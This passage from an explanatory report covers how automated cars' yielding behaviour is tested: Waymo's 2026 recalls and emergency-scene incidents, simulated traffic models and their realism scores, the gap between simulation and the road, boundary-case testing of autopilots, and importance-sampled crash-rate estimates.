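More frames of the same wave also can't show whom it is for if the view is ambiguous, or reveal a decision that a pedestrian hasn't made yet. When the person signalling goes out of view, the car has to determine how long their last signal applies.

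### Encounters with emergency crews

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car wrongly moved off at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's recall filing, the car had stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

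This encounter could have passed a test of gesture recognition, because the car had recognised the officer's signal and followed it. But the car apparently treated the order as over once it could no longer detect the officer. A car that never let an order lapse would have the opposite problem and might keep waiting after the officer had left.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer, and that Waymo says it finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

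The other recall that day concerned closed motorway lanes. Before the recall, a Waymo car tried to overtake a police rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly to keep traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The police were giving an instruction through the way they drove, so a system could have correctly labelled each patrol car as a police car and still missed the instruction.

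In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) had already complained of "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus on fixing the problem. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that it was clearly aimed at Waymo, which was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities.

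The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of times driverless cars met emergency crews without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It also doesn't distinguish between failing to detect a scene and failing to respond to it.

The harm from such an incident can also be hard to establish. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked ambulances on their way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A spokesperson for the city's emergency medical service said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that an officer quickly moved the car and that the delay had no significant effect on patient care. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* recounts that after a pedestrian hit by a bus died in San Francisco in 2023, an internal fire department memo blamed two stalled cars from Cruise, another driverless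 taxi company.

Emergency crews and Waymo also disagree about how well the cars recognise gestures. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said the cars often failed to recognise or respond to officers' hand signals, although Waymo had told them otherwise. He said the cars often froze, which could cause further delays during an emergency.

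Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at over 150 agencies. Training can help crews move a stuck car quickly, as the officer in Austin did. But if a tester uses only officers who know how to signal to a Waymo car, the results may not apply to a road worker who has never seen one.

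## Simulating road users who respond to the car

Testers can't stage the same yielding encounter thousands of times on a real street, so they do much of the testing in simulation. The simplest method is to replay a recording of a real encounter with the new software driving in place of the original car. This works for stop signs, but the people at a junction were responding to the original car and might have responded differently to another one.

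### Replaying a recorded encounter

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Suppose the red car has left the four-way stop and it is the grey car's turn, but the grey car's driver hesitates. In the recording, the automated car sets off after 2 seconds and has cleared the grey car's path after 5. The grey car then moves off and reaches the place where their paths cross half a second later.

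The new software waits one second longer, so it sets off at 3 seconds and would not clear the path until 6. On a real street, the grey car's driver would probably use that extra second to go first. In log replay, the grey car sits still until 5 seconds, then drives into the side of the tested car. This collision is a false failure, because hardly any driver would pull out into a car already crossing in plain view.

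Suppose instead that the grey car's driver was distracted in the recording and didn't move for 8 seconds. The new software again sets off at 3 seconds, but this time it crosses safely and passes the test. A different driver might also have set off at 3 seconds, and the cars would have met in the middle. Log replay can't produce that encounter, so the result may be a false pass.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones, because nothing makes them deviate from their paths. The car can therefore fail a test it would have passed among real road users. It can also pass a test it should have failed, if the replayed driver is more patient than a real one might be.

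Log replay is reasonable when the tested car stays close to the recorded path or must give way to everyone else. Researchers also use it in harder cases. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark with digital copies of 15 real junctions and 800 recorded traffic scenarios. The benchmark replays the other road users' recorded movements to preserve their real behaviour. It counts as closed-loop simulation because the tested car's steering changes where the car goes and what it sees next. To test yielding, the other road users also have to respond to the car.

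### Simulated drivers that follow rules

A common replacement for replayed cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead. *Driving is a Game* (2025) explains how it works in nuPlan, a widely used simulator built from recorded driving. The simulator finds each car's lane on the map, and the formula then uses the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead to calculate its acceleration along the middle of the lane. In its usual form, this is

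acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is the speed its driver would like, *a* is its maximum acceleration and *s* is the gap. The desired gap, *s*\*, grows with the car's speed and with how quickly it is closing on the vehicle ahead.

The formula doesn't account for who arrived first, who is waving, or who is waiting at the side. Until the automated car enters the grey car's lane, the grey car drives as if the junction were empty. If the simulator then treats the automated car as the vehicle ahead, the grey car brakes. With typical settings, a grey car 10 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second would slow at about 2.8 metres per second squared and stop in time. The automated car will therefore often get through if it pushes in, but if it waits for a sign that it may go, the grey car will never give one.

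Montali and colleagues call IDM too accommodating, but Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe in *nuPlan-R* a simulated junction where the car on the right always forces its way through. Both can happen because IDM responds only to what is ahead in its lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Planners Meet Reality* that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias comparisons between planners. IDM also doesn't apply to the pedestrian at the corner, who isn't following a lane.

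### Simulated road users learned from recordings

A learned model can simulate drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Its inputs are usually a map and everyone's recent movements, including the tested car's, and it outputs the next movement of each simulated road user. The simulator advances the scene by a fraction of a second, then runs the model again. If the tested car waits an extra second, the model can respond by having another car go first.

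One such model, SMART, selects from a fixed set of short movements, much as a language model selects the next word. *MixSim* (2023) instead works out each road user's route from the recording, then uses a learned model to control how they drive along it. The grey car would still go straight on, but it could set off earlier, later or more slowly. If a model's selections are partly random, a tester can also run the same encounter repeatedly and get different responses.

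Models that simulate road users fail in two main ways. Each prediction builds on earlier ones, so small errors accumulate, and after a few seconds the simulated traffic may be in a state that was absent from the training data. The models are also trained on how people responded to ordinary driving, so they have few relevant examples when the tested car does something odd.

Simulated road users also crash far more often than real ones. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 8.14% in simulations of nuPlan traffic, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. When a tested car collides with one of these road users, the tester still has to work out which caused the crash.

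### Scoring realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, measures how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. An entry receives a map, the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. It then simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times for each scene, updating the positions of up to 128 road users ten times a second.

Montali and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe nine measures from the 2023 competition. Four cover speed, acceleration and turning, three cover collisions and closeness to other objects, and two cover the car's position relative to the edge of the road. For each measure, the scoring software makes a histogram of the simulated values and uses it to estimate how likely the recorded values are. It then averages the results into a score between 0 and 1, counting collisions and leaving the road double.

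The histogram ignores when each value occurred. Suppose the grey car waited for 4 seconds and then crossed at a steady speed for 4 seconds. If half the simulated speeds are zero and half match the crossing speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.5 throughout, even if the simulated car drives for the first 4 seconds and waits for the last 4. The speed measure therefore gives the same score to a driver who yields and then goes as to one who goes and then stops, though the measures of closeness may detect some of the difference. Ignoring the timing also explains why a perfect copy of the recordings scored only 0.722 overall.

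Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The 2023 winner scored 0.5168 at the time, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), but 0.645 after Waymo revised the scoring. Simulated road users that keep a constant speed and direction scored 0.287 under the revised scoring, and 0.3985 in the 2025 results listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The 2025 version also added a measure of whether cars obey traffic lights.

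Recent models score close to 0.79. *AutoWorld* reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), which uses the realism score as a training signal. SUMO, an established simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

A higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART got the highest realism score, 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the best of the others, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds separate counts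 of collisions and traffic violations for every moving road user, because the challenge scores only selected ones.

Matching average behaviour is also weak evidence that a model reproduces rare courtesy, hesitation or aggression. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a driver who waves someone through out of turn, and a model that never produces this scores 0.2 on those scenes instead of 0.8. Its overall score falls by only 0.0006, less than the difference between *AutoWorld* and *RLFTSim*. A tester interested in yielding may care more about that one scene than most of the others.

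Some ways of improving the score may remove behaviour that testers need. Montali and colleagues note that several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions, although real traffic includes distracted drivers and near misses. Recordings already contain few such cases. The challenge also compares simulated people with real people who were responding to the recorded car, so it doesn't directly measure how the simulated people would respond to a car that acted differently. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with separate driving software that entrants don't control.

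### Generated camera and lidar scenes

Most of these simulators give the software being tested the positions of objects, but an end-to-end model needs camera images or other sensor data, which someone has to reconstruct from recordings or generate.

3D Gaussian splatting, one reconstruction method, turns recorded images into a scene made of many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can then draw the scene from a slightly different position. If the tested car moves too far from the original route, its view includes places the original cameras never recorded, and the images start to degrade.

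In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates the missing parts. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Engineers can give it the car's movements, a layout of the road and other road users, or a written description, and it produces matching camera and lidar data. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

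Waymo says one use of its simulator is to rerun an encounter and check whether its car could safely have gone instead of yielding, which is the comparison needed to find unnecessary yielding. It also says the simulator stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting fails, and that a more efficient version can run longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow lane. The announcement includes no measurements of how well the simulated results match what happens on real roads.

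Waymo's engineers can set the behaviour of other road users, so they could make equally convincing videos of the grey car stopping or going. Whether the automated car should have gone depends on which response is more likely, and even perfect images wouldn't show that.

### Recorded paths and closed-loop scores

A simpler kind of test, called an open-loop test, only compares the software's planned path with the one the recorded driver took. The planned path never changes what happens next, so the test can't show whether a small error would grow or whether another driver would respond badly.

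nuPlan held a public competition in 2023 that included both kinds of test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that the most common open-loop scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, and that scores were much lower in closed-loop simulation. PDM-Closed, a planner from that period, shows how far the two can diverge. It proposes several paths along the lane, simulates them and picks the best. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) gives it an open-loop score of 42 out of 100, but it scored over 92 in closed-loop simulation in *CaRL* (2025). A related planner, PDM-Open, scored 86 on the open-loop test using little more than the car's current motion and the middle of its lane.

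Later work supports this conclusion. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between the usual open-loop measures and closed-loop scores. Luo and colleagues' pedestrian tests of AutoVLA showed the same mismatch. *Closing the Loop* (2025) extends the criticism to models that predict other people's movements.

Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulated traffic. Peng and colleagues tested the same planners among IDM cars and then among learned ones. In the learned version, the cars most likely to interact with the tested car responded to it, while the rest followed their recorded paths. These are the scores out of 100 on nuPlan's harder test scenes:

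| Driver | Score among IDM cars | Score among learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel | 52.44 | 51.12 |

When IDM controlled the surrounding cars, the two PDM planners scored highest, ahead of the path a human had driven. In traffic controlled by a learned model, Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF scored higher than both. Peng and colleagues conclude that the simplicity of IDM traffic helped rule-based planners and that the new version is fairer to learned ones, although RasterModel, also a learned planner, scored slightly lower in it.

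Another possible explanation is that each planner may do best among cars that resemble it. The PDM planners use IDM, so IDM traffic drives much as they predict. Diffusion-Planner and the learned traffic use similar neural networks, and both imitate human driving. The human path's higher score doesn't show which explanation is right, because that path would also score highly in a simulator that replayed everyone exactly, and such a simulator would be useless for testing a car that waited one second longer.

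*Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* also points out that a planner can often score highly on nuPlan without complex manoeuvres such as changing lanes. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a car can negotiate its turn at a junction, even if the simulated traffic is realistic.

### How well simulation predicts the road

All of these comparisons are between one computer test and another. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. In some earlier experiments, only part of the failures seen in simulation recurred on a physical vehicle, and different simulators gave different results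 for the same driver-assistance system.

Of the 235 studies, 179 proposed a way to reduce the gap, but a simulator can improve in one respect and remain wrong in another that matters more. Better camera images, for example, don't make the grey car's driver more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four groups, covering sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one group, and three used all four. Even these studies don't necessarily show that an inaccuracy in the simulator changed a test result.

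*Sim2Val* (2025) provides some direct evidence from the road. Researchers drove a car with an end-to-end model, then recreated events such as junctions and stops in simulation. Each simulation replayed 2 seconds of the recording and then let the software drive for 8 seconds. Results on the road and in simulation were highly correlated for measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane and how close it was to the nearest road user.

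This kind of correlation can reduce the amount of road testing needed. If the researchers have simulated versions of their road events and many other simulated events, they can estimate the average result on the road as

road average − β × (simulated average for the road events − simulated average for all events)

where β is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the estimate can fall by a fraction of up to ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, 100 road events could give about as precise an average as 500 without simulation.

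But a simulation may predict lane-keeping well without predicting who goes first. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 yielding encounters both on the road and in simulation, and the car fails 50 times in each. The failure rates match, but if only 10 encounters fail in both, the simulation has missed 40 of the 50 real failures and raised 40 false alarms. The two results still agree in 92% of encounters, but their correlation is only about 0.16, so using the simulation would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by less than 3%.

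Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that pair each simulated run with a physical one and report every combination of pass and fail. The benchmarks should separate routine encounters from those near the pass mark, where a small difference in timing can reverse the result. For a four-way stop, the physical runs, perhaps on a test track, would need real people who could choose whether to go.

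A simulator can also become less useful as a test as developers fix the errors it reveals. Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017) argues that every car should eventually run without errors in simulation, because its developers will correct or retrain it until it does. After that, only scenarios the car has never seen provide much new evidence.

### The drivers a tester assumes

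The result of a simulated yielding test depends on the mix of road users in it. Suppose the tested car and a simulated driver face each other at a junction, both cautious, and each has a 5% chance of setting off in any second while the other waits. The chance that neither has moved after 10 seconds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the simulated driver instead has a 50% chance of going each second, that figure falls to about 0.06%, even though the tested car behaves the same way.

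A dangerous car can also pass because the simulated drivers give way too readily. Suppose the car goes out of turn in one encounter in ten, but every simulated driver gives way. It can get through 3,000 encounters without a conflict, and the rule of three then suggests that it causes a conflict less than once in 1,000 encounters. If 2% of real drivers don't give way, it will cause one about once in 500. Running another million encounters with the same simulated drivers would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Checking whether the car waited its turn would expose the problem, provided the tester can establish the correct order.

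Testers can run the same encounters with cautious, typical and aggressive populations of road users and report each result separately. This shows how much the result depends on the assumed behaviour, but someone still has to find out which mix is realistic in a particular place. Foretellix expected testers to build scenarios for neighbourhoods with different habits, and thought they might need help from anthropologists and sociologists.

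The cars can also change the mix. In an interview that Foretellix quotes, Toyota's Gill Pratt says that drivers at a four-way stop imagine what they would do in the other person's place, but that they will learn from experience what an automated car tends to do. Foretellix also cites a prediction that New Yorkers would soon discover that self-driving cars always stop for them, and would start crossing whenever they liked. A simulator trained on recordings made before that change would still show most of them waiting at the kerb.

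## Choosing which rare situations to test

In simulation, the tester decides what the other road users do, so an event that is rare on the road needn't be rare in testing. Making the grey car pull out too early takes no more effort than making it wait. But even one junction allows far more combinations of road users' actions than anyone can simulate, so the tester has to choose among them.

### Counting the cases at a four-way stop

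The automated car at the four-way stop shares the junction with the red car, the grey car, the cyclist and the pedestrian. Suppose the tester gives each of these four road users five possible starting positions, four speeds and three intentions. A driver or cyclist can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the pedestrian can use one crosswalk, use the other or stay put. Each road user then has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible starting states, and the four together have

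60⁴ = 12,960,000

If the automated car also has five possible positions and four speeds, the total is about 259 million combinations. At ten seconds per run, one simulator would take 82 years to run them all, and 1,000 simulators would take about a month.

A large company could do that, but the grid is coarse. Doubling both the number of positions and the number of speeds for each of the five road users multiplies the total by 4⁵, or 1,024, and the 1,000 simulators would then need 84 years. These figures also cover only how the encounter begins. If each of the four other road users then decides at five separate moments whether to move or wait, each starting arrangement can develop in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million.

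A tester would learn very little from most of these cases. In many, the road users are too far apart to get in each other's way. In others, they are so close together that no driver could avoid a crash.

### Cases on the boundary between waiting and going

One way to choose is to calculate the point at which it becomes safe to go, then test situations close to that point. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call these critical configurations. They reduce the number of road users by assuming that a car is responsible only for avoiding the nearest vehicle ahead and the first vehicle arriving on a road it has to cross or join. They also treat a road network as a few repeated patterns, such as a stretch of road, a merge or a junction, and assume that a car that drives safely through each pattern drives safely along the whole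 route.

At a junction with a yield sign, this leaves three vehicles. The tested car is travelling at speed *v* and is *d* metres from the critical zone, where its path crosses that of an arriving car with priority. The zone covers *w* metres of the tested car's route. The arriving car is *a* metres from the zone and drives at the speed limit, *V*. A third car is stationary on the tested car's route, *f* metres beyond the zone.

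The tested car approaches under a caution policy, which means that it keeps its speed low enough to stop before the zone. At some point it may switch to a progress policy and cross, accelerating if necessary. Three functions describe what it is physically able to do. B(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*, T(*v*, *x*) is the time it needs to cover *x* metres while accelerating from *v*, and S(*v*, *x*) is the speed it reaches by the end. It can wait safely if

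B(*v*) ≤ *d*

and it can go safely if

*V* × T(*v*, *d* + *w*) ≤ *a* and B(S(*v*, *d* + *w*)) ≤ *f*

The tested car can go only if it will leave the zone before the arriving car reaches it and can then stop before hitting the stationary car.

For example, suppose the tested car is waiting at the edge of a 20-metre zone, needs 5 seconds to cross it, and leaves it at 8 metres per second. On a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour, the arriving car covers 67 metres in those 5 seconds. If the tested car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 8 metres to stop. In the hardest case where it can pass the test by going, the arriving car is 67 metres away and the stationary car is 8 metres beyond the zone. If either is closer, the tested car has to wait.

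When the tested car is merging onto the other road, the arriving car ends up behind it and must have room to stop. The first condition then becomes

B(*V*) + *V* × T(*v*, *d* + *w*) ≤ *a*

Every case has a safe choice, so failing the tested software for a collision isn't a false rejection. The calculation also replaces vague legal phrases such as "immediate hazard" with a distance.

However, its strict rule forbids two cars from being in the critical zone at the same time, even if one is leaving the far end as the other enters. The method also assumes that the others obey traffic law and that the tested car knows who has priority. This leaves out much of what makes the four-way stop difficult, such as drivers waving each other on or having to decide whose turn it is.

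### Results for eight autopilots

Li and colleagues first tested four open-source driving systems that work in separate stages: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into two simulators, Carla and LGSVL. The team found crashes, software failures and traffic violations that random simulation would probably miss.

The same researchers then tested four end-to-end autopilots in Carla: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*). Because nobody had specified how these systems accelerate and brake, the researchers measured it by experiment. The same autopilot drove both the tested car and the arriving car. They ran each case five times because Carla can produce slightly different sensor data for the same scene.

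| Situation | Four autopilots with separate stages | Four end-to-end autopilots |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait safely and go safely | All could do both, but two sometimes left the road |
| Changing lanes | Autoware was too cautious | Three never changed lanes, even with ample room |
| Crossing at a yield sign | Three could wait safely, but violations were common | None waited safely, and LMDrive failed almost every case |
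| Crossing at traffic lights | Three could stop safely and go safely | Transfuser always stopped, InterFuser and MILE never did, and LMDrive failed throughout |

At the yield sign, InterFuser's limit from a standstill was 24 metres. When the arriving car started within 2.5 metres of the zone, InterFuser drove in and often hit it. When the car started between 5 and 20 metres away, InterFuser nearly always entered the zone while the other car was using it. At 30 metres or more, InterFuser crossed safely unless the stationary car blocked the exit. A car that ignored the arriving car would produce much the same pattern, because crossing without looking is safe when there is enough room. Testing only distances of 30 metres or more would therefore have made InterFuser look competent.

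MILE's merging results show why random testing can miss failures. Starting from a standstill, MILE waited when the arriving car was 7.5 metres away and merged safely at 12.5 metres. At 10 metres, it collided in every run in which the exit was clear. If a tester chose the distance at random from 0 to 100 metres, at most one case in 20 would fall between 7.5 and 12.5 metres.

Behaviour near the boundary could also change from run to run. A single run of one merging case would have given an arbitrary result, because InterFuser waited in one run, merged safely in another, drove into the arriving car in a third, and was hit by that car after pulling out in a fourth.

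Li and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that success in a critical case implies success in easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Their later results are evidence against this for learned systems. All four end-to-end autopilots, as well as Apollo, failed at least one case despite passing a harder one. The calculation shows only that a safe choice exists in the easier case, not that the autopilot will make it.

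InterFuser and MILE nearly always crossed safely at the critical moment, when a traffic light had just turned yellow. But when Li and colleagues gave them a light that was already red, both drove through it. They had probably passed the hard yellow-light case because they didn't respond to red lights at all.

These are research systems with top speeds of about 9 to 15 miles per hour, so the results are weak evidence about the cars that companies run on public roads. The results also don't show whether end-to-end systems are worse. Li and colleagues judge the two groups' overall failure rates comparable, although the end-to-end autopilots made more basic errors, such as leaving the road or taking wrong turns.

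### Disagreement with the Carla Leaderboard

The four end-to-end autopilots already had scores from the Carla Leaderboard, a public test in which software drives long routes through simulated traffic. Its score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs two stop signs scores

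100 × 0.6 × 0.8² = 38.4

Li and colleagues ran all four autopilots on four sets of Leaderboard routes. InterFuser scored highest on every set, with scores from 55.8 to 79.5, and had no collisions while merging or at junctions where one road has priority. It collided in both situations when tested in the critical configurations.

Much of the difference comes from how the Leaderboard produces its encounters. The surrounding cars start from a standstill at random places and follow random routes, so few arrive at a distance and speed that make going or waiting a close decision. One of its special situations is negotiating a junction without traffic lights, but it specifies only a time limit of 180 seconds, so it is left to chance whether another car arrives at an awkward moment.

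The score also mixes different kinds of failure. In ordinary traffic, the researchers found that surrounding cars had caused 25 of the 104 collisions, but the Leaderboard penalised the tested car for all of them. On one set of routes, LMDrive had a better penalty multiplier than InterFuser (0.81 compared with 0.70), partly because it completed only 24% of the distance and so had fewer chances to hit anything.

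The Leaderboard did reveal problems that the critical configurations missed. Cars ran red lights and stop signs, and InterFuser stopped in the middle of the road, well short of a red light, and waited through several changes of the lights. Such unnecessary yielding appears only if the test includes ordinary driving.

Neither method gives a failure rate for real roads. Suppose a car fails 5 of 100 critical cases, all equally common on the road. If such cases make up one encounter in ten, they cause one failure in every 200 encounters, but if they make up one in 100,000, they cause one in every two million. Passing all 100 cases gives no failure rate either, since the car may still fail in an untested situation.

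### Testing rare cases often and weighting the results

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on rare cases and still estimate a failure rate. The tester runs rare cases more often than they occur on the road and gives each result less weight to compensate. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017), a paper from the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, cites earlier work that applied this method to lane changes.

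Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that case *x* occurs on the road, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the tester runs it. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if the car failed run *i* and 0 if it passed. A case that the tester runs 500 times as often as it occurs has a weight of 1/500, so on average the estimate equals the true rate. This holds only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every case in which the car could fail.

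Suppose that at four-way stops one driver in 1,000 goes out of turn, and that the tested car fails in 10% of these encounters and in no others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester should expect one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose the tester makes the other driver go out of turn in half of the runs. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 drivers go out of turn and the car fails about 500 times, so the estimate is

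500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The typical error is now about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need around 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of traffic. If one driver in 200 actually goes out of turn, the true failure rate is one in 2,000, five times the estimate.

Emphasising the wrong cases also makes the estimate less reliable. Suppose the car also fails in one in 10,000 ordinary encounters, which roughly doubles its true failure rate. The tester runs only about 5,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 61% chance that none of them ends in failure. The estimate then stays at one in 10,000, half the true rate. If one ordinary encounter does end in failure, it has a weight of nearly 2 and raises the estimate to three in 10,000. The method is still right on average, but a single set of results can badly mislead the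 tester.

### Teaching simulated drivers when to be dangerous

In real traffic, the tester has to decide which of many drivers should do something dangerous, and when. Changing everyone's behaviour all the time doesn't work well, because the weights for successive choices multiply and a few runs can then dominate the estimate. If the tester changes the odds at 20 moments, a run with a weight of 1.5 at each has a total weight of about 3,300, while a run with a weight of 0.5 at each has a total of about one millionth.

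In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make these choices. Reinforcement learning, which improves software by rewarding good results, suffers from the curse of rarity here because the simulated drivers can affect the result at only a few moments. The researchers removed the moments when nothing dangerous could happen from the training data and joined the rest. This method, which they call dense deep reinforcement learning, measured a car's safety between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

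*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part assessment by a group at the University of Michigan. One part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate averaged over natural traffic. The testers treat the driving software as a black box, so an outside body could use the test without the company having to explain its software.

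The results are in a companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity's track, which has traffic lights and roundabouts. The software drove about 3,500 laps among simulated cars whose behaviour varied from lap to lap. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the recorded rate for human drivers in Michigan, which was 3.00 per million miles.

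To check the simulated traffic, the researchers ran it with no automated car and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the recorded figure. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. This is better evidence than most simulators have, but it doesn't show whether people would respond to Autoware as the simulated drivers do.

The crash rate leaves out the perception errors a real car would make, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every object. Importance sampling wasn't strictly necessary for software this poor, since ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to have as many, so the speed-up would matter a great deal.

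The laps also revealed faults, and Liu and colleagues describe three of them. In one, on a small roundabout, Autoware would plan a new path around a car that was edging in, then get stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so testing from a list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

Autoware also crashed several times when it had the right of way, because it didn't slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. Had it followed the rule that right of way is given, not taken, it would have slowed earlier. Autoware yielded unnecessarily too, stopping in the middle of a junction on a green light. Its prediction software didn't take the lights into account, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red one. Stopping like this wouldn't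 raise the crash rate unless another car hit the stationary one.

Li and colleagues would object to counting crashes that the tested car could not have avoided, and they would be right if the aim is to find software defects. But an estimate of how often people will be in crashes should include these crashes, weighted by how often they happen. A tester who wants both to find defects and to estimate crash rates needs to record whether the car could have avoided each crash.

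### A driving examination with a fixed list

The other part of the Michigan assessment resembles a human driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, called the Driver Licensing Test. The 2026 version is called the Behavioral Competency Test. Both cover 14 situations, such as another car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing or a car joining a roundabout.

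For each situation, the researchers chose a few measurements that define a case. When a car cuts in, these are its distance from the tested car and the difference in their speeds. They used 11,701 real examples from a public dataset to see which combinations occur and how hard the drivers braked. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with how hard the human drivers braked. A case is high-risk if it requires braking as hard as the hardest 1% of the human examples. The test leaves out cases that require almost no braking and those that require harder braking than any human driver managed.

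The 2026 test has 783 cases, and the researchers run each one three times. A single collision fails the whole situation, and failing one situation fails the test. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations in both years, but not the same six. These are the results for the situations most closely related to yielding:

| Situation | Cases failed in 2025 | Runs ending in a collision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
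| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Person crosses elsewhere | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Another car turns left across Autoware's path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |

Autoware therefore passed the left turn and the roundabout entry in 2025 but failed them in 2026. It went from failing to passing when another car cut in or drifted over from the next lane. The total of 6 out of 14 doesn't show these changes. The left-turn test had grown from 53 cases to 91, which gave Autoware more chances to fail. But the roundabout test had 40 cases both times, so the number of cases can't explain that change. The cases, the software or the simulator must have differed between the two years.

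The all-or-nothing rule also hides large differences. Turning left across traffic ended in a collision in 3% of runs, and meeting a person away from a crosswalk in 79%, but each situation counts as one failure. The rule does suit situations where even an occasional collision is unacceptable.

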